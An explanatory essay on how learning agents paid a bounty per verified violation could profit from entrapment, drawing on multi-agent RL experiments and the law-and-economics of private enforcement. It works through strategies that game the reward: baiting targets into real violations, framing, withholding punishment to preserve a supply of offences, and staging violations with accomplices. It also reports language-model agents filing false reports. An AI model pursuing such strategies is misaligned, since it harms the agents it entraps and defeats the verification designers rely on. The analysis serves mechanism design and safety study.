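# Entrapment by learning agents that are paid for each violation they punish

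## What it means to pay an enforcer for each verified violation

In a multi-agent system, several AI programs, called agents, act in a shared environment, each with its own goal. Designers usually want the agents to follow certain rules. One way to enforce the rules is to let the agents punish each other, and to pay an agent a bounty each time it punishes a real violation. The agent that can punish is the enforcer, and the agent it may punish is the target. Because a bounty turns other agents' violations into income, an enforcer may profit from entrapment, which means causing a real violation that would not otherwise have happened in order to punish it.

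The simplest example is a foraging game in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022). Eight agents in a two-dimensional world score points by eating berries of several colours. Berries of one colour are taboo and also poisonous, so the rule does the agents some good, but the poison acts after a delay that makes the harm hard to trace. An agent that eats a taboo berry becomes marked, which means the other agents see it change colour but it does not see the change itself. Every agent can fire a "punishing beam" at a neighbour. It normally loses 20 points for firing, but gains a net 15 points if it hits a marked agent.

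### How the agents learn

These agents learn to punish by reinforcement learning rather than being programmed to do it. Reinforcement learning is a form of trial and error in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. The agents in the berry game start with no notion of a norm or a violation. They receive raw pixels and choose actions such as "turn left" and "step forward". A neural network holds each agent's policy, which is the rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. The network also predicts how much reward is coming. Training compares that prediction with the reward received and adjusts the network a little each time.

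An agent of this kind does not chase the next reward alone. It maximises a discounted sum,

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over chance, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0$, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the agent considers only immediate reward; at $\gamma = 1$ it gives all future rewards equal weight. An earlier version of the berry study, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, used 0.99. At that setting a 15-point bounty fifty steps away is worth about 9 points now. So an action that costs a little today and brings on a punishable violation fifty steps later can be worth learning, whereas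 an agent with $\gamma = 0$ would have no reason to take it.

Designers mostly want enforcement in social dilemmas, where each party does better by behaving selfishly but everyone does worse when all of them do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook case, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each, but a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to games that last many steps, where cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than a single action. To test whether a game qualifies, the paper plays a cooperative policy and a selfish one in every pairing and puts the long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. The payoffs are $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for exploiting a cooperator and $S$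 for being exploited. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, and there is a motive to defect, either greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$).

In one of their games, two agents gather apples, and each can use a beam to remove the other from the game for a while. A hit earns no direct reward, but the agents still learned to shoot often when apples were scarce, because a rival who has been removed can't eat any.

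### Why designers pay, and why they check

Berries are plentiful in Köster's world, so the agents don't fight over food. The difficulty is with punishment, which burdens the agent that does it but benefits everyone.

Enforcement can break down when agents avoid the cost of punishing by leaving it to others. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a public goods game with five agents, each holding one token. Tokens put into a common pool triple in value and are split equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own token and loses 0.4, though the group as a whole gains. If each agent fines every non-contributor 0.3, a free-rider pays four fines, 1.2 in all, and would do better to contribute. If one of the four stops punishing, the free-rider still pays 0.9. If a second stops, it pays 0.6, which is still more than the 0.4 it saves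 by not contributing. Both agents that stopped avoid the cost of punishing and see no fall in cooperation. But if a third stops, the one remaining fine of 0.3 is too small to deter free-riding.

This is the second-order free-rider problem, and *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) warns that cooperation can break down altogether if every agent reasons this way. In a related game in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), agents that contribute without punishing always earn more than agents that do both. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes the same dilemma among language models when sanctioning costs tokens. Learning does not solve the problem by itself. When Tang and colleagues gave several standard algorithms a punishing action in four sequential social dilemmas, the extra action often failed to produce cooperation.

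A bounty removes the difficulty by rewarding the agent that punishes. Tang and colleagues call the assumption that punishment directly rewards the punisher "clearly unrealistic". That seems fair for a group of peers left to themselves, but a designer who writes the reward function can make the assumption true. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, in which an agent draws a payment from a "bounty pool" when it flags suspicious behaviour by another agent and a human or automated overseer verifies the flag.

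Without verification that a violation took place, an enforcer would be paid for shooting any neighbour. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) shows what happens when reports aren't verified. Its language-model agents received no bounty, but they competed with one another, and any report, true or false, removed the reported agent from the game. Half the agents had been fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the task. In two of the three environments, those agents filed many false reports, and the rule-abiding agents disappeared nearly as fast as the others. In the berry game, the mark serves as verification. When an agent shoots an unmarked agent, both lose reward, and Köster and colleagues report that their populations first learned to reduce such shots.

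Verification has to rest on something the enforcers do not control. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave each agent an internal reward for punishing behaviour the group disapproves of, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else. The method judges disapproval by what the group has punished before. This raised the group's returns in their own two games. When Tang and colleagues ran the method in a two-player coin game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. This probably happened because the standard of wrongdoing was circular, since with two agents it is whatever the two of them have been punishing.

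### Five ways to collect more bounties

Suppose the check is independent and an enforcer earns a fixed sum for each verified catch. The enforcer can raise its income in several ways, only one of which the designer intended.

An enforcer paid for each verified violation can earn more by getting better at detecting violations, which is what the designer intended the bounty to encourage. In the berry game, an enforcer learns to patrol near the taboo bushes and catches eight violators in ten instead of five, while the number of violations does not increase.

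Framing means making an innocent target appear to have violated a rule. It is impossible in the berry game, where the software assigns the marks, but possible wherever payment depends on evidence that an enforcer supplies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it defamation in *Breaking the Secret*. They propose a bounty for robots and other physical agents that report collusion. The reporter collects the deposits of the agents it exposes, and forfeits its own deposit if the report fails. An agent that falsely accuses two others gains two deposits if the report succeeds and loses one if it fails, so it breaks even if the check accepts one false report in three. If the check accepts only one in a hundred, the agent loses almost a full deposit on average. An accurate check therefore makes framing unprofitable, and a mediocre one can too if the penalty for a failed report is large enough.

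The check that verifies violations can't detect entrapment, because the violation is real. An enforcer might eat all the harmless berries around a target, leaving only taboo ones within reach. This is bait, an action that raises the chance of a violation. When the target eats a taboo berry, the mark that appears is genuine.

An enforcer can also protect its income by punishing fewer violations than it could. Köster and colleagues saw successful punishments rise during training and then fall as the agents learned to leave the taboo berries alone, which means that effective enforcement reduces the enforcer's own income. If the enforcer instead ignores two violations in three, the other agents never fully learn to stop, and it continues to have violations to punish. With eight enforcers present, a rival may collect the reward that one of them passes up, so the tactic suits an enforcer with a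 territory to itself. Liu and colleagues worry about a similar tactic, in which a colluder first profits from collusion and then reports it for the reward. Their remedy is to pay nothing once the damage has occurred. This timing rule is needed in addition to verification because the reported collusion is real and would pass the check.

Finally, the enforcer can stage a violation with an accomplice. One agent breaks the rule by arrangement, the other punishes it, and they share the bounty. In the berry game the scheme would fail, because each hit lowers the pair's combined score by 20 points. The pair gains only when the bounty exceeds the penalty plus whatever they lose by staging the violation. Idowu and colleagues describe a version for collusion, in which agents take turns colluding and reporting to collect the immunity given to whoever reports. Here too, the reported violation really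 happens.

### Occurrence and cause

Verification blocks framing but not entrapment, withheld enforcement or staged violations, because the checks don't examine the enforcer's part in a violation. In the berry game, the rule takes only the kind of berry eaten as input and returns right or wrong. Ye and Steinhardt score violations with a language model that compares an agent's last three rounds of actions with the rules. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the evidence consists of the collusive event, the agents involved and a time. An agent that had proposed the collusion would submit the same evidence as one that another agent had recruited.

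All of these checks establish that a violation occurred, but not what caused it. Replacing a judge that is right nine times in ten with one that is never wrong would stop the enforcer from being paid for framing others, but it would still be paid for violations it induced. If anything, entrapment would become relatively more attractive, since false accusations would no longer earn a reward.

Determining whether an enforcer causes violations requires comparing how often the target violates with how often it would have done so under a passive enforcer, which is the counterfactual violation rate. In any single case, creating a violation looks identical to offering an opportunity that the target would have taken anyway, but this comparison distinguishes them.

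*Criminal Solicitation, Entrapment, and the Enforcement of Law*, by the economist Thomas Miceli (2005), models a drug market in which buyers choose at random among a number of street corners, dealers stand at some of them, and the police add further corners where officers pose as dealers. For example, with ten corners and four dealers, 40 of every 100 buyers find a dealer. If the police add five corners of their own, about 33 buyers try to buy from an officer, 27 find a real dealer and 40 find nothing. About 13 of the 33 would have found a real dealer without the stings, so for them the sting only changed the place of the offence. The other 20 would have found no one to buy from. An enforcer paid for each violation would therefore collect 33 payments, 20 of them for violations that the stings produced.

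Whether those 20 were entrapped is debatable. They were looking for drugs, and Miceli thinks it a weak excuse that they would otherwise have failed to find any. Courts also tend to consider whether a person was already disposed to commit the crime. A clearer case of entrapment is someone who had no intention of buying but gives in to an officer's offers. Miceli concedes that this never happens in the model, where only people already looking for drugs can encounter a sting, and extra stings reduce their number by raising the risk of being caught. Miceli suggests that such a case might require officers who were corrupt or "pursuing an objective other than social welfare". An agent that earns a bounty for each catch has such an objective by design.

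## When provoking a violation pays

An enforcer can leave a target alone or bait it, and the two choices bring different incomes. If the enforcer does nothing, the target violates with probability $q_0$ and the enforcer catches a violator with probability $p$. Each catch brings a net bounty $b$, so the encounter is worth $q_0pb$ on average. Bait raises the probability of a violation to $q_1$ but costs the enforcer $c$, which leaves $q_1pb - c$. Baiting pays when the second amount is larger than the first, that is, when

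$$(q_1 - q_0)\,p\,b > c.$$

Only the extra violations count. A target that would have violated anyway has $q_1 = q_0$, and baiting it just wastes $c$.

This example takes its bounty of 15 points from the berry game of Köster and colleagues, where an agent that hits a marked agent receives 35 points from it and loses 20 for using the beam. The other numbers are illustrative. The enforcer catches eight violators in ten ($p = 0.8$), and bait raises the chance of a violation from 0.05 to 0.35 but uses up 2 points. Without bait, the encounter is worth an average of $0.8 \times 0.05 \times 15 = 0.6$ points to the enforcer. With bait, it is worth $0.8 \times 0.35 \times 15 = 4.2$ points, minus the 2 used for baiting, so baiting gains the enforcer $3.6 - 2 = 1.6$ points per attempt.

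The layout of the berry game gives these numbers some basis. It has 24 types of berry, one of them taboo, so an agent that ate at random from equal numbers of each would break the rule about 4% of the time. If an enforcer cleared the area until only three berries were left within reach, one of them taboo, the chance would be one in three. A harmless berry is worth 4 points, so giving up 2 points to set the bait is equivalent to losing half a berry. The enforcer could lose even less, because it keeps the points for whatever it clears away. But berries in this game regrow quickly, so a cleared patch would not stay clear for long.

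With the other numbers fixed, baiting yields no net gain once the bounty drops to about 8.3 points, or once the bait raises the chance of a violation by less than 17 percentage points. The condition assumes that an agent loses nothing when it tries to punish and fails. That is true in the berry game, where an agent loses the 20 points only if its beam hits somebody. If it also lost 20 points for every miss, a violation would be worth 8 points to the enforcer instead of 12, and the gain from baiting would shrink from 1.6 points to 0.4.

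The target loses much more than the enforcer gains. It loses 35 points when hit, which averages out to 8.4 points each time it is baited. Unlike staging a violation with an accomplice, baiting can be profitable in the berry game because the target has not agreed to anything and bears the penalty itself.

### Targets that learn

So far the target responds to bait the same way every time. But a learning agent that loses 35 points after eating a certain berry will eat that berry less often. Suppose the extra chance of a violation starts at 0.30 and shrinks by 30% after each baited encounter, to 0.21 and then 0.147. The enforcer gains 1.6 points from the first bait and 0.52 from the second, but would lose about 0.24 on the third. So it stops after two baits, having made 2.12 points from this target.

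A larger bounty makes it profitable to bait the same target more times. At 30 points, the enforcer can do so four times, for a total gain of about 10.2 points. The target's learning speed matters even more, and the enforcer gains the most from targets that learn slowly. Neural networks usually change only a little after a single event. If the extra chance shrinks by 1% per encounter instead of 30%, the enforcer can profitably bait the target 59 times at the original bounty, for a total gain of about 43 points.

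Provoking violations also earns more when new targets keep arriving. Köster and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents and drew eight of them for each episode, so an enforcer in their game meets the same 11 others repeatedly. Baiting all 11 until it stops being profitable would earn 2.12 points per target, or about 23 points in total, which is roughly what an agent earns by eating six berries. In an open marketplace, if agents with no experience of the enforcer joined every day, each would be worth another 2.12 points. What earlier targets had learned would make no difference unless they could pass it on to the newcomers.

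Punishment also reduces the violations that would have happened without any bait, as it did in the berry game. Some populations in that experiment had a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Early in training, they broke the rules more and punished more than populations with one taboo. Later, their violations and punishments fell faster and reached a lower level, which Köster and colleagues attribute to the greater exposure to punishment early on. An enforcer paid for each violation would therefore earn more at first, but its income would fall sooner.

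Something similar happened in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, which installed cameras at a busy junction to fine drivers who ran red lights. Governing's *Candid Camera* reports 8,000 violations in 2005, 5,000 in 2006 and 2,000 by August 2007, a pace of about 3,000 for the full year. By then, almost all the ticket money from the junction was going to the company that ran the cameras. This is the pattern one would expect when targets learn and the enforcer's costs stay the same, though nobody was baiting drivers and the counts alone can't show how much of the fall the cameras caused.

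### Punishing less in order to earn more

If punishment reduces future violations, an enforcer may earn more by leaving some unpunished. Whether it does depends on what the target gains by breaking the rule. For example, if a target gains 10 points from each violation and loses 35 for each punishment, breaking the rule remains worthwhile as long as the enforcer punishes fewer than 10 of every 35 violations, or about 29%.

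Suppose the target violates in half of its encounters with a single enforcer. An enforcer that always tries to punish, and succeeds eight times in ten, earns 6 points in the first encounter. If the violation rate then falls by 30% after each encounter, the enforcer's earnings fall at the same rate and never total more than 20 points. An enforcer that punishes only one violation in four earns a little under 2 points per encounter, but the target has no reason to stop. By the eleventh encounter, the lenient enforcer has earned more in total, and it keeps earning while the strict one has very few violations left to punish.

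Withholding enforcement would not work well in the berry game itself. A taboo berry is worth the same 4 points as any other, and there are harmless ones nearby, so the target gains nothing extra by eating a taboo one. Even occasional punishment should eventually teach it to stay away, and an enforcer that held back would only delay the loss of its income. The strategy needs a rule that targets have a lasting reason to break, as they normally do in a social dilemma.

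Dallas came close to this strategy. Its red-light cameras cut violations by half, Engadget (2008) reported, and the resulting budget shortfall led the city to consider installing no more cameras or switching the existing ones off in rotation. Each working camera cost $3,799 a month, and one that was off cost almost nothing. The fine was $75, according to D Magazine's *Red-Light Cameras Are/Were a Bad Idea*, so a camera needed about 51 paid tickets a month to cover its fee even if the city kept all the money. The city manager had already included projected camera income in the budget. Dallas therefore considered reducing enforcement because enforcement had worked, but this isn't evidence that it wanted more violations, since switching cameras off would have saved money whether or not violations rose again.

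An enforcer can also wait for a violation to become more valuable. *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022) describes how, from 1692 to 1818, the English state paid £40 for the conviction of a highway robber, and later for burglars and some others, but nothing if the jury convicted on a lesser charge. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a member named Bennet complained in March 1818 that young offenders were left at large until they were "worth their weight", meaning £40. Bennet was arguing to abolish the rewards and drew on evidence given to a committee, so this is an accusation rather than a measurement. But an enforcer who lives on rewards has no reason to arrest a petty thief early if the thief is worth nothing today and may be worth £40 in two years.

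### How far ahead the enforcer looks

An enforcer bears the cost of bait now and collects the bounty later, so baiting pays only if its discount factor $\gamma$ is high enough. If the bounty arrives $k$ steps after the bait, baiting pays when $\gamma^k (q_1 - q_0)\,p\,b > c$. With the illustrative numbers, the bounty must arrive within 58 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting in the berry game, and within five steps at $\gamma = 0.9$.

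An enforcer that looks far enough ahead, however, also accounts for the violations that its baiting will prevent. Suppose one baited encounter lowers the target's ordinary chance of violating by 30%, from 0.05 to 0.035. Each later encounter is then worth 0.18 points less to the enforcer. Without discounting, the loss over nine later encounters exceeds the 1.6 points gained from the bait.

How heavily an enforcer weighs this loss depends on how often it meets the target and on its discount factor $\gamma$. If meetings are 50 steps apart and $\gamma = 0.99$, the next meeting counts for 60% of its value and the one after that for 37%. The whole future loss then comes to less than 0.3 points, so the enforcer baits. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the loss is about 3.5 points, and the enforcer does better to leave the target alone. An ordinary setting such as 0.99 therefore gives later rewards enough weight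 to make baiting worthwhile, but not enough to make the enforcer protect the supply of violations.

Withholding enforcement requires more patience than baiting. In the example of the lenient and strict enforcers, leniency yields more reward only if the enforcer values each encounter at least 88% as much as the one before. At $\gamma = 0.99$, encounters with the target must be no more than about 12 steps apart. Agents trained with common settings would probably gain from baiting under a wider range of conditions than from withholding enforcement, though they might not discover either strategy.

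### Offences as an input

Economists reached the idea that an enforcer lives off a stock of offences long before anyone trained agents to punish. Gary Becker and George Stigler had proposed in 1974 that private firms should catch and prosecute offenders and keep the fines. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, modelled the industry that this would create. Its output is the number of offenders whom the firms catch and convict, $A$, and it depends on two inputs:

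$$A = A(R, O).$$

$R$ stands for the resources the firms hire, such as investigators, and $O$ for the number of offences. Increasing either one increases convictions. Landes and Posner compare the firms to fishing boats on a lake, where the same effort brings in a bigger catch when there are more fish.

In the model, doubling both the number of offences, $O$, and the resources spent on enforcement, $R$, doubles the number of offenders caught, $A$. So $A = O \cdot p(R/O)$, where the probability of catching an offender, $p$, rises with the resources spent per offence. Offences fall when $p$ or the fine $f$ rises. New firms enter until the fines they collect just cover what they spend, $fA = rR$, where $r$ is the price of a unit of resources.

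In the model, a higher fine therefore always raises the probability of being caught but may lower the number of convictions. It attracts more enforcement but also deters offenders, and the deterrent effect can be stronger. The berry game fits this part of the model closely, since the successful enforcer receives exactly what the violator loses. A designer who raised that transfer from 35 points to 50 could not tell in advance whether enforcers would catch more violations or fewer.

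Landes and Posner call offenders "a source of potential income", so they ask who owns them. Under Becker and Stigler's scheme, nobody owns an offender until a firm catches him. Each firm ignores the fact that its convictions deter future offenders, because other firms bear nearly all of the lost income. Together, the firms convict more offenders than would maximize their combined profits. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would convict fewer offenders, which would lead to more offences and higher profits. The state could get the same result by owning the right to prosecute and selling it to competing firms at the most profitable price. If victims owned the right, enforcement would at first fall between the competitive and monopoly levels, but Landes and Posner expect a single firm to buy up the victims' claims, since it could afford to pay more for them than anyone else.

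Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, put the difference between one enforcer and many into a formula. In their model people gain different amounts from an offence, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and offend if the gain exceeds the expected fine. When the reward equals the fine $F$ and a unit of effort costs $x$, a monopolist chooses the effort

$$E_m = \frac{F - x}{2F^2},$$

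and a large number of competitors choose exactly twice as much between them. With $F = 0.8$ and $x = 0.2$, numbers picked for illustration, competitors catch 94% of offenders. Out of 1,000 people only 250 offend, 234 of them are caught, and the enforcers make no profit. The monopolist catches 47%. Now 625 people offend, and the monopolist catches 293 of them, which is more than its competitors managed with twice the effort.

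Landes and Posner predict that a monopolist obtains fewer convictions, whereas a monopolist obtains more in the numerical example. The results differ because Landes and Posner assume that a 1% rise in the chance of being caught prevents less than 1% of offences, and offences in the example respond much more strongly than that. In both models, an enforcer without competitors profits by withholding enforcement so that more people offend.

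### Enforcers who make their own offences

So far, the enforcer can slow the depletion of the lake but can't add fish to it. Landes and Posner rely on that restriction when they argue that a monopoly in enforcement would last. High prices attract newcomers in most industries, but new enforcers would have no offenders to pursue, because "firms are not free to produce offenders". They leave fabricated offences until later in the paper.

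Baiting removes the restriction. An enforcer that can raise the chance of a violation by $q_1 - q_0$ by spending $c$ points spends an average of $c/(q_1 - q_0)$ points per additional violation. In the worked example it spends 6.7 points per additional violation, and each violation is worth $pb = 12$ points to it. The baiting condition is the ordinary rule for buying any input, which is to buy when the input is worth more than it costs.

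This condition slightly overstates when baiting pays, because an enforcer with limited time that creates more violations has less time for each and is less likely to catch it. In Landes and Posner's model, an extra offence adds $p - p'\cdot(R/O)$ convictions, where $p'$ is the rate at which $p$ rises with resources per offence, and this is always less than $p$. If a 1% cut in time per violation lowers the chance of a catch by 0.5%, an extra violation yields 0.4 catches instead of 0.8. The enforcer then spends 2 points on the bait and earns 1.8. An enforcer with spare time therefore has more reason to bait than a busy one.

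Rivals also affect whether baiting is worthwhile. The $p$ in the condition is the enforcer's own chance of making the catch, which must be at least 44% in the worked example. In the berry game, seven agents can fire at a marked eighth. If all seven were equally likely to get there first, the one that laid the bait would make the catch about 11% of the time and lose an average of 1.5 points per attempt. Rivals who can take the catch therefore protect against baiting. But an enforcer that lays its bait away from rivals, where it can be sure of firing first, keeps its 80% chance. Rivals then make baiting more attractive, because they bear part of the lost future income. The far-sighted enforcer described earlier left the target alone because baiting would reduce its future income by 3.5 points. If seven enforcers shared that income equally, its own loss would be 0.5 points, and baiting would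 be worthwhile again.

Landes and Posner discuss several ways enforcers could enlarge the supply of offenders: inventing an offence, framing an innocent person for a real one, entrapment, and waiting for an attempted crime to become a completed one with a heavier penalty. In a footnote they add that people had raised coyotes and other pests to collect the bounty on them. They doubt that these abuses would be more common among private enforcers than among the police. They argue that framing an innocent person is usually a poor investment because the truth is easier to prove than a lie. An enforcer who waits for the completed crime may lose the offender to someone else, and entrapment would rarely pay because it is a recognised defence in court.

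The argument about entrapment holds for courts but not for a bounty that depends only on verification. A court that hears the defence considers how the offence came about, and an enforcer who expects to lose the case has no reason to provoke the offence. In the baiting condition, the defence brings $b$ close to zero for provoked offences, whereas verification alone leaves it at 15. The argument about waiting is weaker than it looks even for people, because it depends on a rival wanting to make the early arrest, and under the English rewards the rival also earned nothing for an early arrest for petty theft.

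A rise in both violations and catches would not by itself show that enforcers were provoking violations. In *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, Adamson and Rentschler (2021) model a police officer who never baits anyone. The officer divides a fixed budget between patrolling and investigating, earns a bonus for every crime that ends in a punishment, and risks a reprimand for punishing the wrong person. As the bonus grows relative to the reprimand, the officer patrols more and investigates less. Crime falls at first, but beyond a certain point careless investigation weakens deterrence and crime rises again, while the share of crimes that end in a punishment keeps increasing.

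## Experiments with learning agents that are paid to punish

Several researchers have trained or evolved populations in which agents can profit by punishing rule-breakers, to find out whether paid enforcement leads agents to follow rules. None of them looked for entrapment or compared how often targets broke a rule near active and passive enforcers. But their results show how violations and punishments change over time when enforcers earn a bounty, and the rules of each game show whether an enforcer could have provoked a violation.

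### The order of learning in the berry game

The berry game of Köster and colleagues takes place on a grid 33 squares wide and 12 high, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats the wrong berry. From then on, each berry it eats is worth one point instead of four. A hit on a marked agent removes the mark, so the same mark can't be rewarded twice. The payoffs are the same as in the 2020 preprint, and an agent that is hit loses 35 points whether or not it had a mark.

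Each population of 12 agents lived under one of three sets of rules. In some populations no berry was taboo, so nobody became marked and firing the beam always lost points. In others the poisonous berry was taboo. In the rest, a harmless berry was also taboo, and agents could punish others on the same terms for eating it. Köster and colleagues call this second taboo a "silly rule". They trained 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with two.

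The agents began by acting at random. They first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents, and they learned this fastest in populations without taboos, because firing never earned a reward there. In populations with taboos, the number of successful punishments then rose as the agents got better at chasing and aiming at violators, and later fell as violations became less frequent.

Compliance came last because it depends on enforcement. An agent can't see its own mark, so it can learn that a berry is taboo only by losing 35 points soon after eating it. That happens reliably only once other agents are good at punishing. Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison.

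Once this early learning was over, populations with a taboo earned more in total than populations without one, even after subtracting the losses from punishing. Adding the silly rule as a second taboo raised the total further for a while. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods, populations with two taboos earned clearly more than those with one in the fourth and fifth periods, and possibly in the sixth. They propose that this happened because punishing is a general skill. Chasing a marked agent is the same task whichever berry it ate, whereas an agent has to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately. A second taboo gives the enforcers more violators to practise on.

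The amount of punishment also varied between populations under the same rules. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished most in the first fifth of training spent the least time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance. Köster and colleagues take this as a sign that early punishment teaches compliance, though they warn that other differences between populations could be responsible. Baiting would produce the same pattern, because if enforcers in some populations had provoked extra violations early on, those populations would have seen more punishment and their targets would have learned sooner.

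### What enforcers could do about other agents' meals

Violations in the berry game fell even though agents earned 15 points for each violation they punished. These enforcers seem to have had few ways to influence what others ate. They could move, turn and fire, but they could not plant a taboo berry, carry one to a target or disguise it as a safe one. The result is therefore weak evidence that rewarded enforcers do not provoke violations.

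Enforcers could bait a target only by clearing away the harmless berries, and the size of the map makes this difficult. An agent sees a 15-by-15 square around itself, so from the middle of the grid it sees 180 of the 396 squares. To leave a target there with only taboo berries in view, an enforcer would have to clear up to 45% of the map while the berries it had eaten kept growing back. A target near a corner sees only 64 squares, but that is still a lot to clear.

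Köster and colleagues also ran a test, designed for another purpose, that bears on this kind of bait. They took copies of the agents from 20 points in training, put each copy alone in a room with a single object, and timed how long it took to eat the object or fire at it, up to 30 steps. The copies did no further learning in the room. Agents trained with a taboo on the poisonous berry became slower to approach it, and those trained with the silly rule came to avoid the harmless taboo berry too. Agents from populations without rules showed no such change.

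The empty room resembles a patch from which an enforcer has removed every harmless berry. The results suggest that clearing a patch would work on a target early in training, but less well as the target learned. The earlier illustration, in which bait raises the chance of a violation by 30 percentage points, therefore fits an inexperienced target better than an experienced one. But a room with one berry and a 30-step limit is a mild test, since a real target might wait longer with nothing else to eat.

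The main measurements could not have revealed a small amount of baiting. Köster and colleagues counted taboo berries eaten and punishments delivered per episode, summed over all the agents. If deterrence had cut violations from 100 per episode to 20 and baiting had added 5, the count would have fallen to 25, and nobody could have told that 5 were provoked. The fall in violations rules out only baiting that added more violations than deterrence prevented.

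The share of time that agents spent marked fell steadily. This is a little more evidence that enforcers weren't letting violators go, since if they had been, marks should have lasted longer. As Köster and colleagues point out, the share falls both when agents punish faster and when they break fewer rules, so it isn't conclusive on its own. But enforcers also had little reason to hold back, because any of the six agents other than the enforcer and the violator could have taken the bounty.

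### Removing the profit from punishment

The berry experiment has no condition in which agents become marked but their punishers lose points. The populations without taboos had neither marks nor bounties, so comparing them with the others does not isolate the effect of the bounties. The 2025 journal version of *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, by Nayana Dasgupta and Mirco Musolesi, makes the missing comparison in a different game.

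Five agents play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, and after each round they decide whether to punish. Punishing takes 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. The punisher gets 7 or 12 points back, depending on the version of the game, but only if the target defected. Punishing a defector therefore loses the punisher 3 points in one version and gains 2 in the other. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each set-up 20 times, for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds.

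When agents lost 3 points for punishing a defector, no population learned to punish and all of them ended up defecting, even where punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation and agents chose their partners by reputation. When agents gained 2 points for it, they punished enough that every population learned to cooperate.

When punishing was profitable, the outcome also depended on who did the punishing. In some populations agents punished their own partners, which Dasgupta and Musolesi call direct punishment. At first these agents punished cooperators and defectors alike, so cooperating did not protect an agent from punishment. After about episode 140 they punished defectors increasingly often, and cooperation began to rise quickly around episode 350. By episode 475 they were punishing less than agents in any other type of population, because few defectors remained.

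In the populations that combined direct punishment with a choice of partner, about one agent in ten kept defecting. Where partners were assigned at random, cooperation rose and fell slightly in cycles, and punishment moved the opposite way. Dasgupta and Musolesi attribute the remaining defection to the fall in punishment, which left defectors with less reason to change. The cycles can arise without any enforcer withholding punishment to protect its income, although they look a little like that. Agents that earn nothing from punishing cooperators will punish less when most others cooperate, which makes defecting safer again.

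### Provocation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

An enforcer can provoke its partner more directly in this game than in the berry game. Under direct punishment, each agent chooses its move after seeing what it and its partner did in the previous round. An enforcer could defect once, wait for its partner to defect in return, and collect 2 points for punishing it.

Once partners punish reliably, provoking them leaves an enforcer worse off. It is fined 3 points for its own defection, which is more than the bounty it hopes to earn. In the usual form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a partner in one round and being exploited in the next also earns less than cooperating in both. Provocation would have been safer early in training, before agents had learned to punish defectors, but so many agents were defecting then that an enforcer had no need to provoke them.

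That argument is based on the payoffs, and Dasgupta and Musolesi could not have checked it with their measurements. They recorded the share of punishments that fell on defectors, so a partner that defected because the enforcer had defected first would count as a properly punished defector.

An agent's reputation would not reveal the provocation either. In the experiment, reputation rises by 1 for cooperating, falls by 1 for defecting and rises by 2 for punishing a defector. An enforcer that defects in one round, then cooperates and punishes its partner's retaliation in the next, gains 2 points overall, the same as an agent that cooperates in both rounds and punishes nobody.

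In other populations, randomly chosen bystanders did the punishing. An agent could not punish its own partner, so it could not collect the bounty on a defection it had provoked in their game. These populations ended up more cooperative than those with direct punishment, as one would expect if some direct punishers had been provoking defections. However, Dasgupta and Musolesi attribute the difference to the early punishment of cooperators and the later shortage of punishment. Their explanation fits the recorded sequence of events without assuming any provocation.

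The agents learned to pick cooperators as partners nearly every time, whereas agents seeking bounties might have picked defectors. This is only weak evidence against bounty-seeking, since an agent loses points in the game when its partner defects. Each agent used three separate neural networks, for choosing partners, playing and punishing. Unless the bounties also counted as reward for the first two networks, training would not have pushed them to find or create defectors for the third to punish.

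### When the group decides what counts as a violation

The software defines the violations in the berry game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas in the experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues they are defined by the agents' own behaviour. Each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that takes a single image of another agent and predicts whether the group would punish it. The agent trains it on a public record of every time one agent could have hit another with its beam, and whether it did.

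When an agent fires at another, its training then includes an internal reward:

$$\begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the classifier puts the chance of punishment at 50\% or more,} \\ -\beta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, $\beta$ is twice $\alpha$. If the classifier agrees with a fraction $x$ of an agent's shots, the average shot earns $x\alpha - (1-x)2\alpha$, which is positive only when $x$ is above two thirds. Firing indiscriminately therefore loses reward unless most nearby agents are in disfavour.

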